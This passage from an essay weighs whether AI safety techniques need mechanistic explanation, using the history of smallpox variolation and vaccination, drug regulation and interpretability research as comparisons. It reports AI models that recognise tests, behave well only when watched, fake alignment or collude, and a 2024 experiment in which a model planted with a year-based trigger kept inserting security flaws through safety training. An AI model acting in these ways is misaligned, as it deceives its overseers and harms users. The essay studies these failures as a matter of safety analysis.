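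A commenter on Soares's post objected that science often advances by building things, and gave the Wright brothers as an example. In the commenter's account, they started from published aerodynamics, found that much of it was wrong, collected their own data with gliders, and solved steering once they had a glider good enough to practise on. The example supports building as a way to gain understanding. But a glider crash would have killed at most its pilot, and other people could have learned from it, while Soares's argument is about a machine whose first failure might kill everyone.

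### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain also starts from unexplained drugs, as Scherer did, but is more worried by them. In *Intellectual Debt*, a book chapter also published in another version in the New Yorker in 2019, he cites modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. Its manufacturer states on the package insert that the mechanism is unknown. Zittrain says that people take on an intellectual debt when they learn what works without learning why. As with a loan, the benefits come early, and the explanation may come later or never.

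He worries that machine learning is increasing this debt, partly because it is hard to predict how an unexplained system will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, but Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures had not revealed this weakness.

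Unexplained systems can also affect one another. Zittrain describes two Amazon sellers who offered the same book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each rule was sensible by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round (0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268), until the cheaper copy cost more than $1.7 million. Zittrain fears that testing cannot keep up with such interactions. Ten drugs, for example, can be combined in 45 pairs and a hundred drugs in 4,950, not counting larger combinations. AI developers who apply several unexplained safety techniques to one model have a similar problem, because testing each technique alone does not show what they do together.

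Zittrain's broadest worry is that people will stop looking for explanations. Companies hold much of the best data and may be satisfied with answers that work. If public funding also rewards such answers, academics will have less reason to work out the theory.

Even so, he does not ask for an explanation before every use. He writes that "it would be the consummate pedant who refused to take a life-saving drug" because nobody knew how it worked. He wants society to keep a record of where it relies on unexplained answers, and suggests giving researchers access to widely used data sets and algorithms that companies now keep secret. Researchers could then concentrate on the most dangerous cases. He is happy to eat a pizza made from an unexplained AI recipe, but he thinks finding a theory is much more important for AI health predictions because they are riskier.

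Zittrain adds that a theory gives people advance warning, because they can see when it stops working well. Astronomers, for example, saw that Newton's theory of gravity did not fully account for Mercury's orbit. Early vaccinators had no sound theory from which to predict that protection would fade. The old theory of an inborn seed of smallpox would have misled them, because it implied that anyone who had lost the seed was safe for life.

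### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for less understanding than Soares but sets a clearer deadline than Zittrain. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Because these systems would be so autonomous and important to the economy and national security, he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

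Amodei is especially concerned about deception. He writes that testing a model's behaviour for deceit is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answers may be informative, but no one should rely on them. He also notes that developers can discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

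He compares the tool he wants to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, train it to correct them, and scan it again. Anthropic had already tried a small version. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams, some using interpretability tools, worked out what was wrong.

The method was still far from a full scan. Researchers had found over 30 million features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. He was willing to bet that a reliable scan would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

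A tool that detects most problems would fall well short of the full understanding that Soares wants, but Amodei said that interpretability is not all-or-nothing and that each advance improves the odds. He opposed a legal requirement to scan models because the method was so new that nobody could say what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, and to restrict chip exports to China so that democracies could spend part of their lead on interpretability. He expected scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, but that expectation left open what the company would do if a model was ready before the scan was.

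### Which step needs the explanation

None of these arguments rules out every unexplained safety technique. Suppose a developer trains a current chatbot to refuse requests for help with crimes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, this happens Before, so the developer can notice a failure and train the model again. Their argument is only against assuming that the same training would control a superintelligence. Soares's licence applies to making a system more capable, and Amodei is concerned about deploying very powerful systems.

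The effect of demanding an explanation first depends heavily on whether it delays the safety technique or the model. If a company is going to release a model anyway, leaving out a technique that worked in tests will probably make the release more dangerous, unless the technique only hid bad behaviour. The explanation-first view therefore makes most sense as a rule about when to build or release a powerful model. Jenner had no comparable choice because smallpox was already spreading.

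Such a rule needs a threshold, and nobody knows how to measure when Before ends. A cautious regulator would set the threshold well below the level that seems dangerous, in case developers pass the real threshold without noticing. But a lower threshold delays more systems that are harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by asking the world to stop, but that gives up on finding an explanation good enough to justify going ahead.

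It is also unclear how much explanation would be enough. Soares's requirement that researchers predict strange failures is the most useful suggestion, because other people can check whether the predictions come true. But these checks are also tests carried out Before. A theory that passes them gives better grounds for trusting a technique After than a list of good scores does, since it has succeeded on cases that nobody used to construct it. Trusting the technique still means assuming that the theory will hold under the new conditions.

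Partial explanations can also mislead. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no sign of deception, but doesn't know what the other 70% do. They also describe a real case involving networks trained on group operations, a well-defined kind of mathematical problem. One team published an explanation of how the networks solved it in 2023. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. If specialists needed three attempts to explain networks that do a single mathematical task, a regulator should be slow to accept the first explanation of a frontier model that looks complete.

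### The objection to demanding complete understanding

Barez and colleagues report an objection called the "Complete Understanding" trap: some people argue that fully understanding a model before deployment may be impractical or even counterproductive. For general AI services, partial understanding combined with strong safeguards on behaviour may already be safe enough. Waiting would delay the benefits of AI and deprive safety researchers of information from real use that could guide their work. Fully understanding a model is also expensive, and the money could instead fund safeguards that could protect people sooner. One method for tracing a model's computations can take thousands of hours of chip time on a model with 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

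Supporters of complete understanding reply that partial knowledge cannot rule out a hidden failure in a more advanced system. Barez and colleagues themselves recommend that developers should generally be free to deploy AI once it meets rigorously defined practical thresholds, "except in special cases such as high-stakes domains". With this exception, they concede much of what supporters of the explanation-first view want, since those supporters worry mainly about the highest stakes. The objection is stronger against a demand for complete explanations of everyday products. Of the writers above, only Soares, whose licence would apply to any increase in capability, makes that demand.

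Researchers' choices suggest that complete understanding is not close. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly at understanding models fully, but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now gives priority to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading their outputs. The team therefore still looks inside models and still thinks developers need to, but it is no longer waiting for a complete theory.

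Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful about a full account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that the field wrongly concluded from early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. He blames much of the confusion on design flaws in an early image model, where researchers could interpret almost no neurons (the network's basic units) in the last layer. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. If he is right, complete understanding is less impractical than the objection assumes, but researchers would still need a way to predict what the whole model will do in a new situation from what each neuron responds to.

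## The view that both kinds of evidence are needed

Some philosophers of medicine think that being sure an intervention works normally requires evidence of both its results and how it produces them, because each can reveal mistakes that the other misses. Some AI researchers hold the related view that studying a model's internals is one safeguard among several.

### What each kind of evidence adds

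The medical version comes from Russo and Williamson's *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), which Howick was arguing against. According to the thesis, as Williamson restates it in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019), researchers who want to establish that one thing causes another normally have to establish both a correlation and a mechanism. The correlation has to hold even after allowing for other factors that might plausibly connect the two, and the mechanism has to link them in a way that can account for the correlation.

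The second requirement exists because many correlations are not causal. A third factor may influence both things, as the women's different ways of life probably did in the early hormone studies. Researchers may measure so many outcomes that one is likely to show a difference by chance. Two trends may rise over the same years for unrelated reasons, as diagnoses of coeliac disease and the spread of HIV did. Knowing how the parts of a system work helps researchers decide which of these explanations to take seriously. Williamson gives the example of mobile phones. Two large studies found more of certain cancers among the heaviest callers, but the evidence for any mechanism was weak, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) did not consider the causal link established.

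A deliberately absurd trial illustrates the same point. In 2000 someone said a prayer for a randomly chosen group of patients who had been in an Israeli hospital between 1990 and 1996. Those patients had had shorter stays and shorter fevers than the others. Nobody should conclude that the prayer worked, because no known mechanism could carry its effect back in time. Williamson argues that a method which ranks randomised trials above all knowledge of mechanisms cannot easily explain why that conclusion would be unjustified.

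Outcome evidence guards against the opposite mistake of trusting a convincing but false explanation, such as the one behind the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but killed patients. Howick uses such cases against Russo and Williamson, but the cases are consistent with their thesis, under which a mechanism alone never establishes a cause.

Mechanistic evidence also helps researchers judge whether a result applies to a different group. The chemical d-limonene causes cancer in male rats through a protein that only male rats have, so IARC did not extend the finding to people. IARC did conclude that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical found in soot and tobacco smoke, causes cancer in humans. It had no human studies that measured exposure to the chemical and later cancers, but it had excellent animal studies and good evidence that the same process occurs in people.

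Such judgements can change. In 2000 IARC lowered its rating of the chemical DEHP because the way it caused liver tumours in rats and mice seemed irrelevant to humans. By 2011 researchers had found other ways it might cause cancer, some of them relevant to humans, and IARC raised the rating again.

### Causes accepted without a known mechanism

The main objection is that doctors have accepted many causal claims without knowing the mechanism. Howick's examples include aspirin and general anaesthesia. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), the philosopher Alex Broadbent describes a "black box stance", the view that researchers can and should infer causes without knowing what happens between cause and effect.

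Williamson replies that the thesis requires researchers to show only that a mechanism exists, not to know its details. Good trials can sometimes show this without any laboratory work. If several large, well-run trials agree, the effect is big, and researchers can rule out chance, bias and other non-causal explanations, then some mechanism must connect the treatment to the result. He adds that trials rarely meet all these conditions, so other evidence about mechanisms usually matters.

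This reply defends the thesis against most of Howick's examples, but it brings the two sides much closer together. Someone who puts results first can accept that a good enough set of trials proves that a mechanism exists. The remaining disagreement is mostly about cases like the prayer trial, where other knowledge counts against the result, and about treatments that have not had good trials.

Smoking is a harder case for Williamson. Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, points out that by 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer and was recommending public education and limits on smoking in public places. The evidence came mainly from comparing smokers with non-smokers. Wilde thinks such studies made a mechanism plausible but did not establish that one existed.

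The philosopher Donald Gillies therefore proposes a weaker thesis that requires an established correlation but only a plausible mechanism. Wilde objects that this version loses part of the original's motivation. Russo and Williamson argued for the original thesis partly because doctors use causes to explain illnesses, and on their account an explanation has to point to a mechanism that exists. The dispute is partly about what the original thesis says, and *Mechanistic evidence* (2011) identifies several ambiguities in it, including how much evidence of a mechanism it requires.

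### Which reading fits Jenner

Reading the thesis as requiring the details of the mechanism is too strict, because nobody could then have established that vaccination prevents smallpox until the twentieth century, long after whole countries had come to depend on it.

Gillies's version fits the evidence of 1798 well. Doctors already relied on the immunity that smallpox and variolation gave, and they had reports that cowpox gave it too. They could reasonably think that cowpox changed the body in much the same way as smallpox did, though nobody could say what the change was. Williamson's version better fits the evidence from a few years later, when many other doctors had vaccinated patients and found that those patients resisted smallpox. By then chance and bias were poor explanations, so some mechanism had to exist.

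Neither version supports Jenner's claim that the protection was permanent. He had to extrapolate from recently vaccinated people to the same people decades later, and showing that a mechanism exists does not show how long its effect lasts. The best argument for permanence was a comparison with smallpox survivors, who usually stayed immune, but it turned out to be misleading.

Williamson also distinguishes establishing a causal claim from acting on it. A claim is established when people can reasonably use it as evidence for other claims and don't expect later findings to overturn it. A treatment may be worth using before then if it has few drawbacks or if withholding it would do great harm. Vaccination clearly qualified, since smallpox was so deadly. The thesis therefore allows the use of an unexplained intervention but limits what supporters of the intervention should promise. Wilde notes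 that acting too early can also do harm, including making the public less likely to trust later health advice if the early advice proves wrong.

### What drug regulators ask for

American drug law is closer to the results-first view. Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug has had to provide "substantial evidence" that it works, from adequate and well-controlled studies that include tests in patients. The company doesn't have to know how the drug works, but if nobody knows, the label must state that the mechanism is unknown, as modafinil's does.

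Mechanistic evidence can still help a drug win approval. The FDA long expected two convincing trials, but a 1997 law allows it to accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence". In its guidance, the agency counts strong evidence about a drug's mechanism as one kind of confirmatory evidence.

Evidence of mechanism can count for much more when a disease is too rare for an ordinary trial. In early 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's dangerous inherited liver disorder with a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation. In November 2025 two senior FDA officials proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such treatments, and the agency set out the approach in draft guidance in February 2026. Developers have to identify the specific biological fault behind the disease and aim the treatment at it. They also have to know how the disease usually develops without treatment, confirm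 that the treatment changed its target, and show that patients improved.

The pathway works within existing law, so a good theory cannot entirely replace results. Doctors can learn a lot from a few patients if they know exactly what is wrong, can check that they have corrected it, and know that untreated patients would almost certainly have got worse.

A similar argument applies to ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a newborn's blood outside the body. Early studies suggested that it raised survival in one lung condition from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood very well how it worked. Researchers nevertheless ran at least five randomised trials, in which babies assigned to ordinary care died. Williamson thinks the trials were arguably unnecessary. Howick might agree for a different reason, since he accepts evidence of very large effects without randomisation.

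### The same question in AI

Showing that an AI safety technique has some mechanism is easy and not very useful. If two copies of a model differ only in the technique and get different test scores, something must connect the technique to the scores. But the mechanism may be that the model has learned to recognize tests, which would not protect anyone after release. *What do we need to establish about a mechanism?* (2015), a short article on the medical debate, acknowledges that researchers sometimes need the details of a mechanism before a causal claim is credible. Claims about AI safety techniques often require those details.

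Barez and colleagues think developers particularly need mechanistic evidence to find intentions that a model's answers do not reveal, or to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They treat the two kinds of evidence as checks on each other. Researchers can use odd behaviour to decide where to look inside a model, then run further tests of behaviour to check whether they have understood what they found. For example, if a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, signals that the model is being deceptive, the probe may be wrong, so researchers should alter the activity it responds to and see whether the behaviour changes.

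They are less sure that this need is permanent. Developers might not have to understand a model if they could guarantee its safety in some other way, but researchers disagree about whether that will happen. Barez and colleagues also warn that people cannot always control a mechanism they have found. A change that corrects one model's behaviour may fail on another model or in a different setting.

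The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda used to believe that studying models' internals was the only realistic way to make very reliable safeguards. He now doubts that either interpretability or behavioural tests will provide such safeguards for a superintelligence. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no complete account of a real model to check them against. Proving that a model contains no deceptive process is also very hard, since researchers may have failed to find it. He thinks critics of behavioural tests often overlook these problems when they recommend interpretability instead.

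Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one layer of defence. Probes need so little computing power that they can run all the time, and they can trigger a slower, more computationally demanding check when they flag something suspicious. Researchers might also alter a model's internal activity so that it does not detect that it is being tested, which would make ordinary tests more informative. Even a tool no more accurate than existing ones would help if it made different mistakes.

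The scientists, company staff and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research took a similar position. They recommended several layers of protection, from testing before release to preparing society for failures. They listed interpretability as one way to check a system, but said it was unclear how much practical value it adds beyond simpler methods.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither law requires developers to explain a model's internal computations before releasing it. The published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards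 work. Some developers also examine a model's internals before release, but they use the findings as additional evidence and do not require a full explanation before release.

### Why layers bring the question back

Using several layers may look like a way to avoid the demand for explanations. If no single safeguard has to be perfect, perhaps nobody has to understand any of them completely. But the benefit of an extra layer depends on when it fails:

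chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the second misses half of the actions that the first misses, 5% get past both. If they always miss the same actions, 10% get past both, and the second safeguard adds nothing.

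Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate.

Developers can measure some of this without any theory by running both safeguards on the same 1,000 dangerous prompts and counting how many get past both. About 10 would suggest that the safeguards fail independently, and about 100 would suggest that the second one is useless. But this count applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Two safeguards might make unrelated mistakes on ordinary requests and still both fail against a model that behaves well only when it believes someone is watching. Developers need some idea of what each safeguard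 relies on to foresee such a failure.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which shows that several safety methods can fail together. Barez and colleagues think this is probably because the model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent, so ordinary safety training has nothing to correct. Simple probes of the model's internal activity did better in later work, predicting almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave. However, a planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that a model develops by itself.

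Dung and Mai tried to work out in advance which techniques share their weaknesses. They compared seven techniques under seven conditions that might make them fail. Five of the techniques are fairly compatible with current training methods or might become so. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the other four work as follows:

- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback has another model choose the better answer, following written principles.
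- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra cost or lower performance | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
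| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour causes broad misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
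| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them gives much less protection than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, although both may fail when good behaviour does not carry over. Nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. The other two techniques would require developers to build AI quite differently, at a high cost.

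These are informed guesses, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They did not estimate how likely each condition is, and two techniques with the same weakness may not fail on the same occasions. They are also inconsistent about one of the two costly techniques, iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for AI systems to solve. In their table, they mark it as having no problems with deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

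The analysis suggests that a developer needs only a rough account of why each safeguard works to combine them sensibly. Dung and Mai needed only such an account, not a trace of a network's computations, to see that human feedback will fail when people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

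## How can anyone tell whether the intervention worked?

Whichever of these views people hold, they need to find out whether an intervention works. Smallpox doctors got better at this over about eighty years, moving from a trial on six prisoners to experiments with an untreated comparison group. James Jurin, the physician who tabulated deaths in the 1720s, asked whether variolation protected people from catching smallpox later, and whether it was much less dangerous than catching smallpox in the ordinary way. He supposed that settling both questions would end the dispute, at least among physicians, according to the James Lind Library's *Thomas Nettleton and the dawn of quantitative assessments*. The early tests gave much better evidence about the danger than about the protection.

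### Six prisoners at Newgate

On 9 August 1721 the surgeon Charles Maitland variolated six prisoners, three women and three men, at Newgate in London. In return, they would go free. The Princess of Wales was thinking of having her daughters variolated and wanted to know whether it was safe. Weinreich (2019), in *Unaccountable Subjects*, found that the six had already been pardoned on condition that they be transported to the Americas as convicts. Historians had long believed that they were facing execution.

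*Mr. Maitland's Account of Inoculating the Small Pox* (1722) describes the trial day by day. Maitland made cuts in both arms and the right leg of each prisoner. Three days later the cuts were less inflamed than he expected, and he suspected that his smallpox matter, which was at least 15 hours old, had been too weak. He repeated the operation on five of the prisoners with fresh matter but had none left for the sixth, Richard Evans. Evans had had smallpox in prison the previous September, and he never reacted. The other five developed mild smallpox, and all six left the prison in good health on 6 September.

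Maitland then gave one of them, 19-year-old Elizabeth Harrison, a challenge test, which means deliberately exposing a protected person to the disease to see whether the protection holds. He sent her to Hertford to nurse a maid and then a boy of about ten, both of whom had smallpox. She had to share the boy's bed every night. After six weeks she was still well.

Only five of the prisoners provide evidence about the danger of variolation, because Evans was already immune. Natural smallpox killed nearly 19% of patients in the largest count of the next year. If variolation had been equally deadly, there would still have been about a 36% chance that all five survived (0.813^5). The test of protection relied on Harrison alone. Maitland had no unprotected person spend the same six weeks beside her, so he could not tell how likely she would have been to fall ill without variolation.

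Comparing deaths after variolation with deaths from natural smallpox can miss the harm to people infected by variolated patients. That October, Maitland variolated Mary Batt, a child of two and a half, who had about 20 pustules and recovered fully. Six of her family's servants, who had hugged and carried her while the pustules were out, caught smallpox, and one maid died. Maitland cited the servants as proof that variolation gave people real smallpox. But the comparison would record Mary as a success and count the maid's death, if at all, as a death from natural smallpox.

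### Nettleton's count

Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Halifax in Yorkshire, took up variolation during an epidemic in December 1721. He met strong local opposition and decided to compare deaths from natural smallpox with deaths from variolation. In June 1722 he wrote to Jurin, then secretary of the Royal Society, that 270 of 1,245 people with natural smallpox in his area had died, while all 55 of his own patients had survived. By December he had figures from towns across the north of England, showing that 636 of 3,405 people with natural smallpox (18.7%) had died, and none of the 61 people variolated in the area. In a letter quoted by the James Lind Library, Nettleton called his method "the Merchant's Logick", meaning that he added up profit and loss to see which was larger.

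Sixty-one patients may seem too few to compare with 3,405, but a modern calculation shows that they were enough to establish a good deal. Suppose that every variolated person had the same chance, *p*, of dying, and that one patient's death did not make another's more likely. The chance that all 61 would survive is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 61 times. The next step is to find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

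(1 − *p*)^61 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/61) ≈ 0.048

None of Nettleton's 61 patients died. If their true death rate had been above 4.8%, the chance of that result would have been less than one in twenty, so 4.8% is called the 95% upper limit. Among the people around them who had caught smallpox, the death rate was 18.7%. At that rate, the chance of 61 survivors in a row would have been about one in 300,000. Nettleton's patients almost certainly faced a lower risk than those people, although the calculation cannot show that variolation was the reason.

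Nettleton's record of 61 patients without a death does not show that variolation was harmless. Larger counts soon put its death rate at about 2%. At that rate, a doctor with 61 patients has a 29% chance of seeing no deaths, so Nettleton's record was partly luck.

Earlier reports from Constantinople had been even more encouraging. In an account the Royal Society published in 1714, a physician wrote that thousands of people had undergone variolation there in eight years and that none had died. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu made a similar claim in her letter of 1717. Turkish inoculators may have been safer, since they made shallower cuts than the English did. But nobody seems to have kept count, which makes these reports much weaker evidence than Nettleton's count of zero deaths. A historian of medicine in the region, quoted by the James Lind Library, knew of no local comparison of death rates.

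### The running totals

In Boston, Zabdiel Boylston variolated 247 people during the epidemic of 1721 and 1722, and 6 of them died. According to the full title of his book, he treated "all sorts of persons", of every age and constitution, not only healthy ones.

Jurin set out to collect every British case. He advertised in the Royal Society's journal for reports and received more than 120 letters. He also took unusual care to prevent his own opinion, which favoured variolation, from affecting the results. The James Lind Library's *James Jurin* describes several of his precautions:

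- He asked his correspondents for all their cases, so that they would not send only the successes.
- He compared deaths, because doctors could argue about whether a case was mild or severe.
- When someone died after variolation and the cause was disputed, he counted variolation as the cause. He also published the details, and tables showing how the risk changed if readers disagreed.
- He kept the original letters and asked for patients' names, so that he could investigate later if a variolated person seemed to have caught smallpox again.

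One correspondent explained why a full count was needed. If anything went wrong after variolation, he wrote, "the world presently sings of it", while people never heard of many of the successes.

Jurin published new totals almost every year until he left his post in 1727. John Gaspar Scheuchzer, a Swiss physician in London, produced the last set in 1729.

| Count | Deaths from natural smallpox | Deaths after variolation |
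|---|---|---|
| Nettleton, northern England, 1722 | 636 of 3,405 (18.7%) | 0 of 61 |
| Boylston, Boston, 1721–22 | 844 of 5,759 (14.7%) | 6 of 247 (2.4%) |
| Jurin, Britain, to 1725 | 2,848 of 17,151 (16.6%) | 10 of 481 (2.1%) |
| Scheuchzer, Britain, to 1728 | 3,008 of 18,229 (16.5%) | 17 of 845 (2.0%) |

Modern accounts differ over some of these numbers. The James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* gives Jurin's total up to 1725 as 13 deaths among 624 people, but the death rate is still 2.1%. Scheuchzer's 845 people all developed smallpox from the inoculation. Another 13 had an imperfect case and 39 showed no effect.

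The agreement between the two countries is reassuring because the operators and their methods differed. Evidence accumulated slowly. *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries* reports that doctors variolated only 857 people in Great Britain from 1721 to 1727, and 37 in 1728.

Natural smallpox killed about one patient in six, but a healthy person deciding whether to undergo variolation might never catch it. Jurin therefore also worked out what share of people eventually died of smallpox. In London's death records, it accounted for about one death in fourteen, or 7%, but many of the other deaths were of babies who had not lived long enough to be exposed to it. When Jurin left out conditions that killed only very young children, the share rose to almost 12%. On these figures, if 1,000 people past infancy underwent variolation, about 20 would die of it. Without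 variolation, nearly 120 of them would eventually die of smallpox.

That comparison assumes that variolation protected people for life, which Jurin's data could not show. He had few long-term reports on his patients, and he wrote that it would take much more time and many more cases to be certain. He also did not know how often variolated people were later exposed to smallpox, so he could not tell whether those who stayed healthy were immune or had avoided infection. After eight years, he had a numerical answer only to his question about danger.

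### Massey's objection

Isaac Massey, apothecary to Christ's Hospital in London, accepted Jurin's arithmetic but objected to his comparison. In 1723 he pointed out that many people who died of natural smallpox were poor, already ill or badly looked after, whereas variolated patients were usually healthy and had families who could pay for good care. He argued that a fair comparison required the two groups to be "as near as may be on a Par". Massey thought natural smallpox would kill no more than one patient in forty if everyone received the same care.

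If Massey was right that natural smallpox killed only one in forty well-treated patients (2.5%), variolation offered very little, since it killed about 2%. But he offered this number as an opinion, and it would mean that poor health and neglect caused about five in every six smallpox deaths. William Wagstaffe, a London physician, similarly argued that nearly all variolated patients were children and that only 1% of children died of natural smallpox. If so, variolation would have been more dangerous for them than the disease.

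Boylston's results are a partial answer, since his less carefully chosen patients did almost as well as Jurin's. Benjamin Franklin's figures from a Boston epidemic in the early 1750s are more useful because he separated two groups with different living conditions. Among white Bostonians, 8.9% of those with natural smallpox died, compared with 1.2% of those variolated (23 of 1,974). Among black Bostonians, the rates were 12.8% and 5.0% (7 of 139). Variolation was safer in both groups, so different proportions of black and white patients cannot explain the overall result. But death rates differed a good deal between the groups, as Massey would have expected, and richer or healthier people within each group may still have been more likely to choose variolation.

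Massey had identified what is now called confounding, in which some other difference between two groups affects the result. Jurin's figures probably exaggerated the benefit for this reason. But Massey's objection gives little reason to think there was no benefit, because the difference in deaths was about eightfold and he had no evidence that other causes had so large an effect. Researchers solved the problem in the twentieth century with randomised trials, and AI developers largely avoid it by comparing two copies of one model.

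### Watson's experiments with mercury

By the 1760s variolation had become safer, but many variolators still prepared patients with mercury, which was supposed to counteract the smallpox poison. William Watson, physician to London's Foundling Hospital for abandoned children, doubted that it helped. The James Lind Library's *William Watson's use of controlled clinical experiments in 1767* describes how he tested mercury on children who were due for variolation anyway.

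Watson dealt with Massey's problem by making the groups alike. The children were of similar ages, ate the same food, wore similar clothes and slept in the same dormitories. Within each experiment, he variolated them at the same time with the same matter. He gave some mercury and others a mild laxative. He gave a third group nothing, to see what nature would do "unassisted".

He had the hospital's attendants count the pocks on each child. Doctors had known for over a century that patients with few pocks usually recovered and that those covered in them often died. He could not compare deaths, because variolation by then killed fewer than one patient in 500, and he would have expected no deaths among his 74 children whatever he gave them.

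| Experiment | Preparation | Children | Average pocks | Most on one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October, matter from an early sore | Mercury and a laxative | 10 | 7.2 | 25 |
| | Mild laxative | 10 | 5.7 | 30 |
| | None | 11 | 26.2 | 200 |
| November, matter from a mature sore | Mercury | 8 | 72.0 | 440 |
| | Mild laxative | 8 | 26.9 | 64 |
| | None | 7 | 17.9 | 60 |
| Last experiment, matter from a late sore | None | 20 | 51.0 | 250 |

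In October the untreated children had the most pocks on average, and in November they had the fewest. In each month, one child accounted for much of the difference. Without the boy who had 200 pocks, the untreated average in October falls from 26.2 to about 9. Without the child who had 440, the mercury average in November falls from 72 to about 19.

Watson could not allow for this, because the average was the only statistic he could calculate. He concluded that mercury added nothing to a mild laxative and that matter from a late sore gave worse results than matter from a fresher one. A modern test that uses the order of the counts instead of their size found no statistically significant differences between prepared and unprepared children or between the three kinds of matter.

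Watson was right that he had no good evidence for mercury, but he was too confident about the late sores. His experiment was better designed than anything Jurin had, but with only seven to eleven children in a group, it could easily have missed a real but moderate difference between the preparations. The modern result therefore does not prove that they were all equally good. AI researchers face the same problem when they compare average scores from a few runs, because one unusual run can reverse the ranking of two techniques.

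### Jenner's challenge tests

Edward Jenner had to show that cowpox protected people from smallpox, the question Jurin had left open. He could test this quickly by variolating people who had had cowpox and checking whether they resisted the infection. Variolators already repeated the operation on anyone who did not react, so they knew that a resistant person's arm became slightly inflamed for a few days and no illness followed.

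Jenner's *An Inquiry into the Causes and Effects of the Variolae Vaccinae* (1798) describes 23 numbered cases. Most of the early ones concern people who had caught cowpox at work. Joseph Merret, a gardener, had it in 1770. Twenty-five years later Jenner variolated him repeatedly without giving him smallpox, and he stayed well while living in a house with relatives who had smallpox. John Phillips had cowpox at nine and resisted variolation at 62.

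Jenner selected these striking cases himself. He did not count everyone in the district who had had cowpox and report how many later caught smallpox. He also offered explanations for the failures he mentioned. Abraham Riddiford, a farmer, caught smallpox after an infection from a horse's sore heels, which Jenner believed to be the origin of cowpox. Jenner concluded that the horse matter protected people reliably only after it had passed through a cow. Elizabeth Sarsenet, a dairymaid, caught smallpox after having cowpox sores on her fingers, which Jenner attributed to her not having felt generally ill. He may have been right in both cases. But if everyone who catches smallpox after cowpox is judged not to have had cowpox properly, no case can count against the claim that cowpox protects, so a fair test has to define a proper case before anyone knows the result.

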